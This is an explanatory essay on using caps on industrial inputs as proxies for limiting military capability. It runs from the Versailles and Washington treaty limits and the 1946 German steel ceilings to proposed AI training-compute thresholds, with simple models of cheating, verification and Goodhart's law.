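# Limiting industrial inputs to limit military or dangerous capability: from steel ceilings to AI compute caps

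## How a cap on an input can stand in for a limit on a capability

Governments have often tried to limit a rival's military strength, or a dangerous technology, by limiting one of its inputs. The Allies who occupied Germany after 1945 capped German steel production. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps accounts of uranium and plutonium. Since 2023 lawmakers have written rules for artificial intelligence (AI) based on the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model. These inputs can be counted in tons, kilograms and computing operations, but the capabilities people fear are harder to quantify. Nobody can directly measure a state's fighting power or say in advance everything an AI system will be able to do.

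Here, an input is something used to produce a capability, and a capability is what a state, a weapon or an AI system can do. When officials cannot measure a capability, they may measure an input as a proxy. The method's reliability depends on how closely the input tracks the capability. Most arguments about the method, from the disarmament conferences of the 1920s to the present, concern how close that relationship is and whether anyone can verify the amount of the input without spying.

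### Caps, denials and thresholds

A cap, or ceiling, is a quantity that the parties bound by it may not exceed. Some caps are voluntary, such as the limits on battleship tonnage that the naval powers agreed to in the 1920s and could withdraw from. Victors have imposed others on defeated states. An imposed cap comes with inspection rights that a state would not grant to an equal, but the defeated state has strong reason to evade it, and it lasts only as long as the victors are willing to enforce it.

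A country can deny supplies to another without its agreement. In wartime, it can do so by blockade. In peacetime, the United States and its allies used CoCom, the Cold War system of export controls against the Soviet bloc. On the podcast Horns of a Dilemma, the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno compared CoCom with today's controls on technology sales to China. Denying supplies does not set a limit on how much the target may have. The target may make the goods itself, smuggle them or do without, and the denying side has no right to inspect.

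A threshold is a quantity above which duties such as reporting or testing begin, without a ban. In an example from a 2026 article in the defence-policy magazine War on the Rocks, the United States and China would declare in advance any AI training run above a set amount of computation and accept monitoring of it. The article describes such warning as "a weaker bargain than a capability cap", but one that makes surprise less likely while both sides continue developing. A state that expects a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to join. A poor proxy also does less harm in a threshold than in a cap, because the developer of a harmless project that exceeds the number has to do some paperwork rather than give up the project.

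Input caps, which ration a technology without outlawing it, are unusual in arms control. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish treaties that deny states an underlying technology, treaties that ban a weapon or limit its numbers, and rules on how armies may use a weapon in war. They point out that none of the agreements they review from 1868 to 1936, which covered poison gas, aircraft, submarines and warships among other things, tried to stop the spread of the underlying chemistry or engines.

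### The arithmetic of a cap

A simple model shows what rationing can achieve:

weapons output = total input × share given to arms × output per unit of input

Suppose a country makes 20 million tons of steel a year, gives 5% of it to arms factories, and gets one gun from every 10 tons they use. The factories receive 1 million tons and make 100,000 guns. A cap then cuts steel production to 5 million tons. If the government raises the military share to 20%, the factories still receive 1 million tons and make 100,000 guns, so the cap does not reduce arms production at all. Civilians absorb the whole cut, with their steel falling from 19 million tons to 4 million.

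Whoever sets the cap therefore needs to know the largest share the state could take from civilians in an emergency, and the peacetime share is a poor guide to that. Suppose the largest share is 50%. The cap would have to fall to 2 million tons, a tenth of former output, just to hold production at 100,000 guns, and to 1 million tons to cut it to 50,000. A limit that low would wreck the civilian economy without disarming the state.

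Efficiency wears a cap down more quietly. If output per unit of input grows by a fraction *g* each year, then after *t* years the same quantity of input yields (1 + *g*)^*t* times as many weapons. The cap has lost half its force when that figure reaches 2, which happens after

*t* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

At *g* = 3%, a plausible rate for a mature industry, the output that a fixed cap permits doubles in about 23 years. At *g* = 100%, which is nearer to the pace of algorithmic progress in AI, it doubles every year. Over a decade, that output rises by about a third at 3% growth and about a thousandfold at 100%. To hold capability steady, regulators would have to cut the cap by about 3% a year in the first case and by half every year in the second.

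Germany's war economy was something like a real trial of the model, with blockade and bombing in place of a cap. *War of attrition* (Harrison and Voth, 2025) reports that the German index of war production tripled between early 1941 and the summer of 1944 despite both. The share given to arms explains part of the rise. By 1943 German civilians were consuming 20% less than at the 1939 peak. British investigators later compared 21 heavily bombed towns with 14 largely untouched ones, and found that the bombed towns had lost 13.7% of their total output but only 6% of their war production. Harrison and Voth describe the civilian economy as a "shock absorber" for war production.

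Allied raids on Schweinfurt in 1943 destroyed up to half of Germany's capacity to make ball bearings, which almost every military machine needs, but the American bombing survey found no measurable effect on essential war production. Germany had more bearings than it needed, and its managers used fewer, found substitutes and sent what was left to the war plants.

It is harder to say how much efficiency contributed. Budraß, Scherner and Streb (2005), in *Demystifying the German “armament miracle” during World War II*, set out the usual calculation. Arms output roughly tripled between early 1942 and July 1944 while the arms workforce inside Germany grew by about 30%, so output per worker more than doubled. That is around 40% a year, a rate at which a capped arms workforce could double its output in about two years. But they distrust the index behind this calculation, so the 40% is best read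 as an upper figure. The armaments ministry under Albert Speer started the series from two weak months and included repaired equipment and goods from occupied countries. In the audits of seven aircraft firms, Budraß and his co-authors found that output per worker rose mostly before 1942, through learning by doing, as workers got faster at tasks they repeated. Later growth owed more to extra labour and machinery.

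Cutting off inputs did eventually reduce arms production. In the last year of the war, Allied bombers turned to railways, canals and bridges, and arms output fell one or two months after rail shipments did. Factories had no other way to move coal in bulk, and by then there was little civilian consumption left to cut. Harrison and Voth attribute the result to economic warfare combined with defeats on every front.

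### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, described a problem that anyone who controls a proxy may face. An observed statistical regularity, he wrote, "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected. The invented country's 5% military share is such a regularity, because it describes a government at peace with no cap to evade.

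*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms, and each has a counterpart in the limiting of inputs. Regressional failure, the simplest, occurs because every imperfect measure contains noise, so some of the states or AI models under a cap will be stronger than their inputs suggest, whichever measure is chosen. Extremal failure occurs when a relationship that held over the ordinary range breaks down outside it, as the military's peacetime share of steel does once steel output falls to a quarter of its earlier level. In causal failure, the regulator's intervention breaks the link between input and capability. Steel output and arms output may both reflect a strong engineering industry, and a ceiling on steel leaves the engineers and their machine tools in place. In adversarial failure, another party with its own aims sees which quantity the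 regulator has chosen and works around it.

A rule in economic policy may only have to withstand a bank looking for a loophole, but an arms limit by definition faces a determined adversary, because nobody would cap the inputs of a state they trusted.

### The cost of checking

A numerical limit is of little use unless the other side can check it, and checking has drawbacks of its own. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) examine why rivals rarely agree to limit arms, even though they should be able to keep the same balance of power without wasting money on an arms race. Fear of cheating cannot fully explain this, because a state can always prove its honesty by letting inspectors in.

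Their model has one state that may arm in secret and a rival that watches it. In each period secret arming costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*, and the rival detects an attempt with probability *τ*. Let *S* be the value that a deal saves the two sides together, and *G* what the cheat gains by ending up armed instead of caught. Leaving aside the discount on future payoffs, the cheat stays honest only if

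[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

The left side is the most the cheat can expect to lose when the deal collapses, and the right side is the expected profit from arming. A state that can arm faster needs closer monitoring. With *S* = 10, *G* = 40 and *k* = 1, the rival must be able to catch 22% of attempts if secret arming has a 10% chance of success per period, and about 63% if the chance is 20%.

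Inspectors who look for forbidden weapons also learn where the permitted ones are, how well they are guarded and what is missing from the stores. Coe and Vaynman conclude that a deal is possible only if the inspected state can safely allow enough monitoring to deter cheating. Sometimes spies and satellites can provide enough information without inspections. The interwar powers could limit battleships because they did not need inspectors to check compliance. They failed to limit aircraft and armies, which would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how little it had in its arsenals. In Iraq in the 1990s, the office responsible for hiding weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without also learning about his security.

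The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. But there are few of them, so they are better evidence that the trade-off can block a deal than of how often it does. How much doubt to tolerate also remains a political choice. In 1963, as War on the Rocks recounts, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests and the United States asked for seven, though neither figure was derived from seismology.

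Coe and Vaynman make the case for capping inputs in a footnote. They suggest that the interwar powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Inspectors would not have had to distinguish military lorries from civilian ones, spies could probably have spotted violations from outside, and any state that broke the ban would have needed longer to mechanise its forces. But civilians would have had to go without cars and lorries. Coe and Vaynman leave such deals out of their model and call for more research on them.

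A cap on an input disrupts less civilian activity when the input has few other uses. A ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb, is easier to verify than a ban on making it into weapons, because production takes a few large plants and a long time. Weaponisation is small, quick work that could happen at any number of military bases, so inspectors would have to enter all of them.

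Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work War on the Rocks applies to AI, explain such differences with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use of a technology from civilian use. Integration is how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy, and so how much an inspector would learn by accident. A warship looks nothing like a freighter, so observers can monitor a navy from a distance even though shipyards are full of secrets. A uranium plant looks similar whether it makes reactor fuel or bomb material, but it stands apart from the rest of the military and the economy, so governments can accept inspectors. With motor vehicles and cyber weapons, military use is hard to tell from civilian use, and the technology is widespread. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a dead zone for arms control, and they expect military AI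 to fall into it.

Their evidence covers finished weapons and the platforms that carry them. It leaves out components such as microprocessors, and the means of production, so a pessimistic conclusion about AI weapons does not necessarily apply to chips. War on the Rocks places AI computing somewhere in between. A large training cluster is an industrial plant with a visible power supply, but it may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes at different times.

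### Five tests

The model and the problem of inspection suggest five conditions for a cap to work. Denials depend mainly on the first three, since the side imposing them never gets to inspect. Thresholds can work even if all five conditions are met less closely.

1. The input is necessary. Goodhart's law concerns statistical regularities, and a physical requirement is sturdier: a state that lacks fissile material cannot make a nuclear weapon, however hard it tries.
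2. The input tracks the capability closely. The share given to arms and the output per unit must stay fairly steady, or the parties must be able to revise the cap faster than these change.
3. Substitutes are few. Old stockpiles and imports count as substitutes here, along with different materials and designs.
4. Outsiders can measure the input without exposing secrets. A meter at the gate is better than an inspector on the factory floor.
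5. A breach takes long enough to allow a response. A battleship took years to build, which gave rivals time to lay down their own. How much time they need depends on where the cap sits. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons tolerates looser monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs matter far less to a rival that already has a hundred.

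## Limits on arms factories and warship tonnage, 1919–1936

After the First World War, the victors imposed limits on Germany's arms factories and weapons stocks in the Treaty of Versailles (1919), and voluntarily limited the tonnage of their own battle fleets in the Washington Naval Treaty (1922). Neither set of limits outlasted 1936. Writers on the collapse still disagree about whether the negotiators counted the wrong things or their governments failed to act on what they knew.

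### Licensed factories

The Treaty of Versailles cut the German army to 100,000 men and limited its guns, rifles and ammunition to match. It allowed fortress guns 1,500 rounds each up to a calibre of 10.5 cm and 500 rounds each above that. But a working arms industry could rebuild stocks, so the Allies also restricted production. *Chapter II.—Armament, munitions and material (Art. 164 to 172)*, published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, prints the clauses with notes on how the Allies applied them. Under Article 168, Germany could make arms and "any war material" only in factories that the Allies had approved, and the Allies could restrict the number of factories. All other arms works had to close within three months, including those that only designed or stored weapons. Article 170 banned imports and exports of war material, so Germany could not buy arms abroad or sustain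 a large arms industry on foreign orders.

Article 168 tried to limit the share of German industry given to arms but did not limit total output. Steelworks, machine-tool makers and engineers stayed in business. *From Versailles to Baghdad* (Tanner 1992) describes a January 1919 memorandum in which Marshal Foch, the Allied commander, proposed broader controls on military spending, industrial investment and the arms potential of the whole German economy. A committee under the French minister Louis Loucheur wanted to destroy Germany's military-industrial capacity. The Allied Supreme Council at first rejected the committee's plan because the Americans opposed it, but the plan shaped later talks. The final treaty did not control the military budget, and Germany later invested heavily in military research.

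### What the inspectors found

An Inter-Allied Military Control Commission supervised disarmament on land, with smaller commissions for ships and aircraft. Its members could go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked. Germany paid for the commissions, and the Office of the Historian's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)* puts the military commission's bill at 21.8 million gold marks. Tanner counts 33,381 inspections by about 400 officers and 1,000 support staff. Inspections took place in only 39½ months of the Commission's life, an average of about 28 a day.

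The longest list of the weapons destroyed comes from a speech that Adolf Hitler gave as chancellor on 16 March 1935. He said Germany had delivered 6 million rifles and carbines, 130,558 machine guns, 59,897 gun barrels and 15,714 military aircraft. Hitler had reason to stress how thoroughly Germany had disarmed, since he introduced conscription the same day. But the New York Times had printed similar figures in May 1922, including 5.9 million rifles and 104,000 machine guns. A newspaper column, TribLive's *What arms inspections wrought*, puts the number of factories under supervision at 7,000.

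It is harder to estimate how much the inspectors missed, because they had no starting count. The German army had demobilised and disposed of weapons before the inspectors arrived. The treaty also left "war material" undefined, so officers had to decide case by case whether items such as sporting rifles counted. At one plant in Saxony, they found 600 hidden barrels for 105 mm guns. They paid informers up to 2.5% of the value of what was found, using money the German government had advanced. According to TribLive's column, German liaison officers warned sites of coming visits, and arms were moved secretly between depots.

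Inspectors also wanted to stay inside the most important factories. Germany argued that the right to visit as often as necessary did not include the right to remain. Foch overruled the objection, and the Commission stationed eight officers in Essen, the centre of the arms industry.

In 1921 the Allies sped up disarmament by threatening to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland. French and Belgian troops occupied it in January 1923 over unpaid reparations, and German passive resistance stopped most inspections for almost two years. That year the Allied ambassadors also changed the Commission's voting rule from majority to unanimity. This gave a veto to British officers, who thought the French were using disarmament to cripple Germany, and the work slowed.

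When inspections resumed, officers made more than 2,000 visits in five months and judged that Germany had complied in 95% of cases. The other 5% included a General Staff that should have been abolished and arms works that had not fully converted to civilian production. The percentage was a poor measure of danger, because a working General Staff mattered more than stray rifles. The Allies considered these violations serious enough to delay their withdrawal from the Rhineland.

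By the mid-1920s the Allies wanted a settlement with Germany more than a complete inventory of its arms. Germany accepted its western borders in the Locarno treaties of 1925 and joined the League of Nations in September 1926. According to the Office of the Historian's *Section V.—General articles (Art. 211 to 213)*, a protocol of 12 December 1926 set the Allied control commission's departure for 31 January 1927, although talks on fortifications and war material were unfinished. Days before the protocol, the Manchester Guardian had reported that the German military was making aircraft, bombs and poison gas in the Soviet Union and importing them. The League took over a right to investigate but never used it on Germany.

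### Dyes and airliners

The Allies could close a shell factory with little harm to the civilian economy, but not the dye works, which used many of the same chemicals and much of the same equipment as gas production. The online history *Disarmament* explains the Versailles gas clause largely as a response to the size and sophistication of the German chemical industry. Article 171 banned poison gas along with materials "specially intended" for making it. That wording made the offence depend on purpose, which an inspector could not determine by looking at a tank of chlorine. Article 172 obliged Germany to disclose how it had made its wartime gases, but German chemists still knew the methods. According to a TribLive column, the continued production came to light only when an explosion at a chemical factory killed 11 people.

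The Allies first banned all aircraft manufacture, civil and military, for six months. The Office of the Historian's *Section III.—Air clauses (Art. 198 to 202)* dates the return of civil production to May 1922. To tell airliners from bombers after that, the Allies drew up nine rules based on such things as speed, ceiling and load. Rules like these date quickly because airliners also get faster. According to the Office of the Historian's *Aerial navigation (Art. 313 to 320)*, the Allied ambassadors approved seven of the rules in June 1921, referred the other two to the Supreme Council, and had to revise the set by 1925.

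In 1926 the Allies dropped these restrictions. A new agreement let civil aviation develop but allowed no more than 36 members of the armed forces to hold pilot's licences over the next six years. German commercial aviation then grew rapidly. When the government announced an air force in March 1935, it could draw on an established industry and on crews that the army had secretly trained at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union. Tanner also lists German work on tanks at Kazan and on gas at Saratov. Aircraft and chemicals fall into Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone for arms control.

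### Tons at Washington

Battleships were much easier to count, and the naval powers had a strong motive to count them. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, say the main purpose of the Washington treaty was to avoid a costly arms race. The limits were on finished weapons, so tonnage was a less remote proxy than steel or factories. The treaty text, in ibiblio's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), allowed each navy these totals:

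| Navy | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---:|---:|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The Washington Naval Treaty defined a capital ship as a warship, other than a carrier, of more than 10,000 tons or with guns larger than 8 inches. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun above 16 inches, and apart from a few named exceptions, no party could lay one down for ten years from November 1921. Navies had six months to disable their surplus ships and eighteen to scrap them. For later construction, the parties exchanged keel-laying dates, dimensions and displacements, which required no inspectors.

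The powers needed an agreed measure of tonnage because a ship's weight changes with what is on board. A navy that must cross the Pacific carries far more fuel than one that stays in the Mediterranean. If fuel had counted, American designers would have had to give up guns and armour to make room for oil. The treaty therefore defined "standard displacement" as the weight of a ship complete, manned and ready for sea, with ammunition, stores and drinking water, "but without fuel or reserve feed water". It also fixed the ton at 2,240 pounds. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, points out that no ship ever sailed in this condition, and that an American ship would still be somewhat weaker than an Italian one of equal tonnage. The compromise worked well enough that the powers used it again in 1930.

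A rough check suggests that tonnage was a good proxy for the fighting power of battleships, although StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* argues that it hid an American advantage. The 18 American capital ships carried 192 heavy guns and Britain's 20 carried 166, but the British guns were larger on average. The weight of a shell rises roughly with the cube of the gun's calibre. On that basis, if the American fleet's firepower is set at 100, the British fleet's is 103 and the Japanese fleet's is 55. On the same scale, the tonnages that the three navies kept were 100, 106 and about 57. This comparison ignores armour, speed and gunnery.

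The naval race moved to smaller ships. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* notes that the treaty did not limit the numbers of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. Surface warships other than capital ships and aircraft carriers could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry 8-inch guns. Navies began building cruisers as close to 10,000 tons as they could, so the upper limit became the normal size. A conference at Geneva in 1927 tried to limit these ships and failed. The London treaty of 1930 succeeded for the United States, Britain and Japan, though France and Italy stayed out. Its text, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, applied standard displacement to all surface warships and defined it separately for submarines.

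Countries cheated as the limits tightened. Naval Gazing describes the cheating as extensive and says Japan's Mogami-class cruisers were probably the worst violation of the tonnage limits. Japan gave them 6.1-inch guns, the largest that the London treaty allowed on a light cruiser, then replaced them with 8-inch guns once the treaties had lapsed.

### The Deutschland class

Germany was not a party to the Washington treaty, and the Treaty of Versailles still restricted its navy. Article 190 allowed Germany to replace its old battleships with armoured ships of up to 10,000 tons, less than a third of the Washington limit for a new battleship. A conventional battleship of that size could have done little more than guard the coast.

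German designers looked for ways to get more fighting power out of the 10,000 tons. A welded hull and other weight savings left more of the tonnage for guns and armour, according to the Office of the Historian's *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)*. The first ship, the Deutschland, was launched in 1931, and the class became known as pocket battleships. Each carried six 11-inch guns, while a British cruiser of the same nominal tonnage typically had eight 8-inch guns. Shell weight rises roughly with the cube of the calibre, so an 11-inch shell weighs about 2.6 times as much as an 8-inch one, and the German ship could fire nearly twice the weight of shell in a broadside.

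Some of the gain in firepower came from exceeding the tonnage limit. The Office of the Historian's notes place the class within the limit, but all three ships weighed more than 10,000 tons, the first by around 6%. An extra 6% in weight does not double a ship's firepower. Efficient design accounts for part of the gain, and much of the rest came from a gap between two treaties. Tanner notes that the Versailles treaty limited the ships' displacement but not the calibre of their guns. The Washington treaty limited calibre only for its signatories, and Germany was not one of them. If Britain had built the same ship, its 11-inch guns would have made it a capital ship, and its tonnage would have counted against Britain's limit of 525,000 tons. Tanner reports that the British were worried by German innovation in shipbuilding but took no steps to stop it.

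### Bad proxies or missing enforcement

Germany rearmed partly through gaps in the Versailles limits, using airlines, research spending and pocket battleships while keeping to the numbers. But the decisive breaches were of the treaty's plainest limits, which suggests that poor proxies did not destroy the system. In March 1935 Germany introduced conscription, publicly discarding the ceiling of 100,000 men, and the League Council condemned the move but did nothing more. Three months later Britain agreed that Germany could build up to 35% of British naval strength, and up to 45% in submarines, which Versailles had banned outright. In March 1936 German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland.

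In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) use this history to argue against AI treaties. They argue that the other powers knew about Germany's violations but lacked the political will to punish them, and the record supports this. The record fits less well with their claim that meaningful verification is almost impossible against an adversary regime. The inspectors missed a good deal, but the Allies knew enough to act, and when they were willing to do so in 1921, Germany gave way. Richard Shuster, in *German Disarmament After World War I* (Routledge), also treats the Allied disarmament of Germany as effective at first. In his account, the gains disappeared as the Allies' ideas of the post-war world diverged, with Britain unwilling to enforce every military article.

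The secret violations still mattered, because they shortened the time Germany needed to rearm once it broke the treaty openly. Tanner doubts that the secret reserves of the 1920s mattered much, because even with every illegally trained man mobilised, the German army would not have matched France's active forces, and it had no heavy weapons. Tanner takes the forbidden research and testing more seriously, since they kept German designers from falling behind. Even so, the other powers had some time to respond in 1935, and they did not use it.

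Stricter enforcement would have had its own drawbacks. The occupation of the Ruhr had halted inspections, and Germans saw the foreign officers as a constant humiliation. General Wilhelm Groener argued in 1933 that the ban on conscription had pushed young men into paramilitary groups, including the Nazis. Groener, who had been Germany's defence minister until 1932, was hardly neutral, but Tanner also concludes that the political side-effects eventually outweighed any gain in security.

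Neither explanation fits the naval treaties very well. Japan resented being held to three tons for every five allowed to Britain and the United States each. In December 1934 it gave two years' notice of withdrawal, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. A better definition of a ton would not have kept Japan in, and the other parties had no breach to punish because the Washington treaty allowed members to leave this way.

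A new treaty in March 1936 kept the 35,000-ton limit on individual battleships but dropped the limits on each navy's total tonnage. Japan refused to join it or to share its building plans. In June 1938, according to the Office of the Historian, the United States, Britain and France concluded that Japan was exceeding the battleship limit and raised their own limit to 45,000 tons. Japan was by then building the Yamato, which displaced more than 60,000 tons.

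## The 1946 ceilings on German industry and how they were calculated

In March 1946 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, which jointly occupied Germany, agreed on ceilings for most of its heavy industry. The Treaty of Versailles had licensed arms factories but let German steelworks keep operating. The new plan limited steelworks too, along with dozens of other industries from cement to motorcycles. To set the ceilings, economists estimated what the German population would need in peacetime, and the Allies treated heavy industry beyond that as war potential.

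### From Morgenthau to Potsdam

Henry Morgenthau, the US Treasury secretary, proposed the harshest version of the idea. His department's programme of 1 September 1944, printed in Teaching American History's *Documents on Plans for Postwar Germany* (1944), would have destroyed the German arms industry, split most of the country into two states and placed the Ruhr under international control. Countries that Germany had devastated would have received its industrial plant. Four days later, according to Henry Stimson, the war secretary, some members of a cabinet committee wanted to turn the Ruhr and the Saar into farmland.

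These planners had seen Germany rearm from a civilian base after 1919. At Quebec that month, Roosevelt and Churchill (1944) wrote in *Memorandum initialed by President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill* that "bitter experience" had shown how easily German metal, chemical and electrical industries could convert from peace to war. *Memorandum From the Department of the Treasury* rejected the belief that destroying weapons and arms works would be enough. The Treasury wanted to eliminate all three industries to rule out another German war within a generation. It considered political and military controls essential, but did not trust them to restrain a strong industrial Germany for 20 or 30 years. A steelworks, once removed, would stay removed even if the Allies lost interest in inspections.

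Stimson told Roosevelt that the Morgenthau plan was neither possible nor likely to work. Germany had been the largest supplier to ten European countries, and its trade supported about 30 million more people than its soil could feed. Stimson was willing to put the Ruhr under trusteeship or foreign ownership, but he warned that economic oppression would "breed war". The plan never became official policy, though industrial disarmament remained an American aim.

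In April 1945 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff issued directive JCS 1067 to their commander in Germany. The text, printed in German History in Documents and Images as *Directive to the Commander in Chief of the U.S. Occupation Forces* (1945), barred him from taking steps to rehabilitate the German economy beyond those needed for the occupation's aims. It required him to impose whatever controls industrial disarmament needed, and to do nothing that would raise basic living standards above those of any neighbouring Allied country, which, read literally, made the poorest of those countries the limit.

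The Potsdam Agreement of August 1945 turned these aims into a common policy. A conference draft, *Proposed Agreement on the Political and Economic Principles*, restricted production of metals, chemicals, machinery and other goods needed for war to Germany's approved peacetime needs. The Allies would destroy the surplus plant or take it as reparations. The final agreement, excerpted in the US military government's *A year of Potsdam, the German economy since the surrender* (OMGUS, 1946), limited average German living standards to the average of European countries other than Britain and the Soviet Union. It also required that Germany keep enough resources to live without outside help. The planners had six months to find a level of industry that would disarm Germany but still let it support itself.

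### Working back from shoes and bread

In September 1945 an American board under the economist Calvin Hoover produced a first estimate. The Governmental Affairs Institute's *Study of Policy Guidance Provided for US Military Government in Germany, WWII* reports that the board recommended a standard of living equal to Germany's in 1932, in the depths of the Depression. Even at that level, the board doubted that the Allies could impose severe industrial disarmament while maintaining a minimum standard of living and covering the costs of occupation. It left higher officials to choose among these aims.

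A four-power committee and its technical staff then held 64 meetings over six months. They assumed that 66.5 million people would live in Germany in 1949, that its eastern border would follow the Oder and Neisse rivers, that foreign markets would accept its exports, and that the four zones would operate as one economy. Germany had lost about a quarter of its agricultural resources with the land beyond that border, but the planners expected Germans expelled from the east to make up for the lost population.

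The planners multiplied the assumed population by an allowance for each person, and added an amount for export where they expected to sell the goods abroad:

- Shoes: 66.5 million people × 1.7 pairs = 113 million pairs.
- Paper: 66.5 million × 26 kg = 1.73 million tons, plus 400,000 tons for export, making 2.13 million tons.
- Textile fibre: 66.5 million × 10 kg, including 2 kg for export, = 665,000 tons.

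An error in the population estimate would affect every such figure. The Hoover board had assumed 70 million people, which would have raised the shoe requirement to 119 million pairs. Robert Murphy, the US political adviser in Germany, described the Allies' disagreement over population in a telegram of March 1946, *United States Political Adviser for Germany (Murphy) to the Secretary of State*. The British general Brian Robertson insisted that a larger population would require a new plan. His French colleague, Louis Koeltz, refused to let a larger population change the trade balance, and Vasily Sokolovsky, for the Soviet Union, expected the population to be smaller.

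After setting the allowances, the planners balanced foreign trade. Germany would export goods worth 3 billion reichsmarks at 1936 prices and import no more than that, compared with imports of 4.2 billion in 1936. Up to half the export earnings could pay for food and fodder. OMGUS estimated that this would support a diet of about 2,700 calories a day, with plenty of grain and potatoes and little meat. The planners then worked out how much coal, metal, machinery, chemicals and electricity the country would need to supply its people and pay for its imports. Anything above those levels became available for reparations.

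Disarmament made it harder to balance trade. Banning domestic production of synthetic fuel, rubber, nitrogen and bearings would raise these products' share of the import bill from 5% to 14%. Germany had previously paid for imports by selling machinery and chemicals, but the plan cut exports of metal products to 37% of their 1936 value and chemicals to 42%. To compensate, exports of coal, coke and potash had to rise to 122% of their 1936 value, and consumer goods to 109%. If foreigners did not buy these goods, the Allies would have to pay for German food.

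### The bans and percentages

The plan banned arms, aircraft and seagoing ships. It also banned magnesium, new aluminium, beryllium, vanadium from certain slags, radioactive materials, hydrogen peroxide above 50% strength, radio transmitters, heavy tractors and the larger machine tools. It would also eliminate factories making synthetic oil, synthetic rubber, synthetic ammonia, and ball and roller bearings, but allowed them to run until Germany could import and pay for these goods.

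For industries that served both war and civilian life, the planners made the cuts deeper where they saw more military importance. The main levels, from OMGUS, were these:

| Industry | Pre-war level | Level for 1949 | Share kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Machine tools | RM 645 million (1938) | RM 74 million | 11.4% |
| Private cars | 245,000 (1936) | 40,000 | 16% |
| Heavy engineering | RM 1,394 million (1938) | RM 432 million | 31% |
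| Steel | 19.2 million tons (1936) | 7.5 million tons of capacity | 39% |
| Basic chemicals | RM 920 million (1936) | RM 368 million | 40% |
| Light engineering | RM 2,291 million (1938) | RM 1,145 million | 50% |
| Electrical engineering | RM 3,000 million (1938) | RM 1,500 million | 50% |
| Electric power capacity | 15.2 million kW (1936) | 9 million kW | 60% |
| Cement | 11.7 million tons (1936) | 8 million tons | 68% |
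| Pharmaceuticals | RM 413 million (1936) | RM 332 million | 80% |

Potash mines, most of the building trade, and makers of furniture, glass, ceramics, bicycles and small motorcycles could expand as far as materials and money allowed. The Allies wanted as much coal as possible, including at least 45 million tons a year for export. The planners expected industrial output, excluding building, to fall to about 50–55% of its 1938 level.

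Some of the figures were forecasts rather than caps. Germany could exceed the forecasts for shoes, paper and textiles unless the Allied Control Council, the four-power governing body, decided otherwise. Lucius Clay, the American deputy military governor, told the council that the plan's purpose was to let reparations start early. He wanted the figures for light industry to vary with world markets, but treated the limit on steel capacity as a long-term disarmament measure.

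### The bargain over steel

Germany would keep enough plant to make 7.5 million tons of steel ingots a year, but could make no more than 5.8 million tons without the Control Council's approval. The council would review both figures, and Germany would keep its older steelworks where practicable. These numbers came out of a negotiation in which the opening positions were far apart. Time magazine reported that the Soviet Union began at 3 million tons and Britain at 12 million. By December 1945, according to Murphy's telegram *United States Political Adviser for Germany (Murphy) to the Secretary of State* (1945), the positions were closer:

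| Power | Position in December 1945 | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 10.5 million tons | Germany must be able to support itself |
| United States | 7.8 million tons | Germany needs exports to pay for food |
| France | 7 million tons | The Ruhr and Rhineland should be under international control |
| Soviet Union | No single figure, but about half of 11 million tons | Steel beyond minimum civilian needs is war potential |

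Sokolovsky wanted Germany to pay for its imports with coal, potash, zinc and light manufactures instead of steel and machinery. Clay replied that Germany's peacetime steel capacity had been 25 million tons, so even the British figure would mean losing most of it. He added that Washington would not pay for German food much longer. Sokolovsky said that Germany could still make war, and Clay answered that it could not be a very big war.

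Clay was also under pressure from his own government. According to the Governmental Affairs Institute, the State Department suggested 3.5 million tons, which Clay thought more drastic than any other power wanted. He rejected it, but it influenced him to go below 7.8 million, and he proposed 5.8 million as a compromise. The British would have preferred 9 million and insisted on a capacity of at least 7.5 million. The final agreement limited annual production to Clay's 5.8 million tons and capacity to the British minimum of 7.5 million.

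The British and the other three powers then disagreed about whether their steel agreement meant basing the plan on 5.8 million or 7.5 million tons. The economists needed a steel figure to work out the levels of other industries. In a January telegram, *United States Political Adviser for Germany (Murphy) to the Acting Secretary* (1946), Murphy reported Robertson's complaint that a plan based on 5.8 million tons would turn Germany into a wilderness. Robertson said the British had accepted 7.5 million on the understanding that Germany would actually produce that much. Clay called the difference too small to be critical, while Sokolovsky said the higher figure would leave Germany able to wage a new war. In February, Press' *Disarmament in Germany* (1946) reported that the other three powers held to the lower figure.

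Murphy's telegrams contain no estimate of how many weapons either tonnage would allow. He thought Allied unity mattered far more than the figures.

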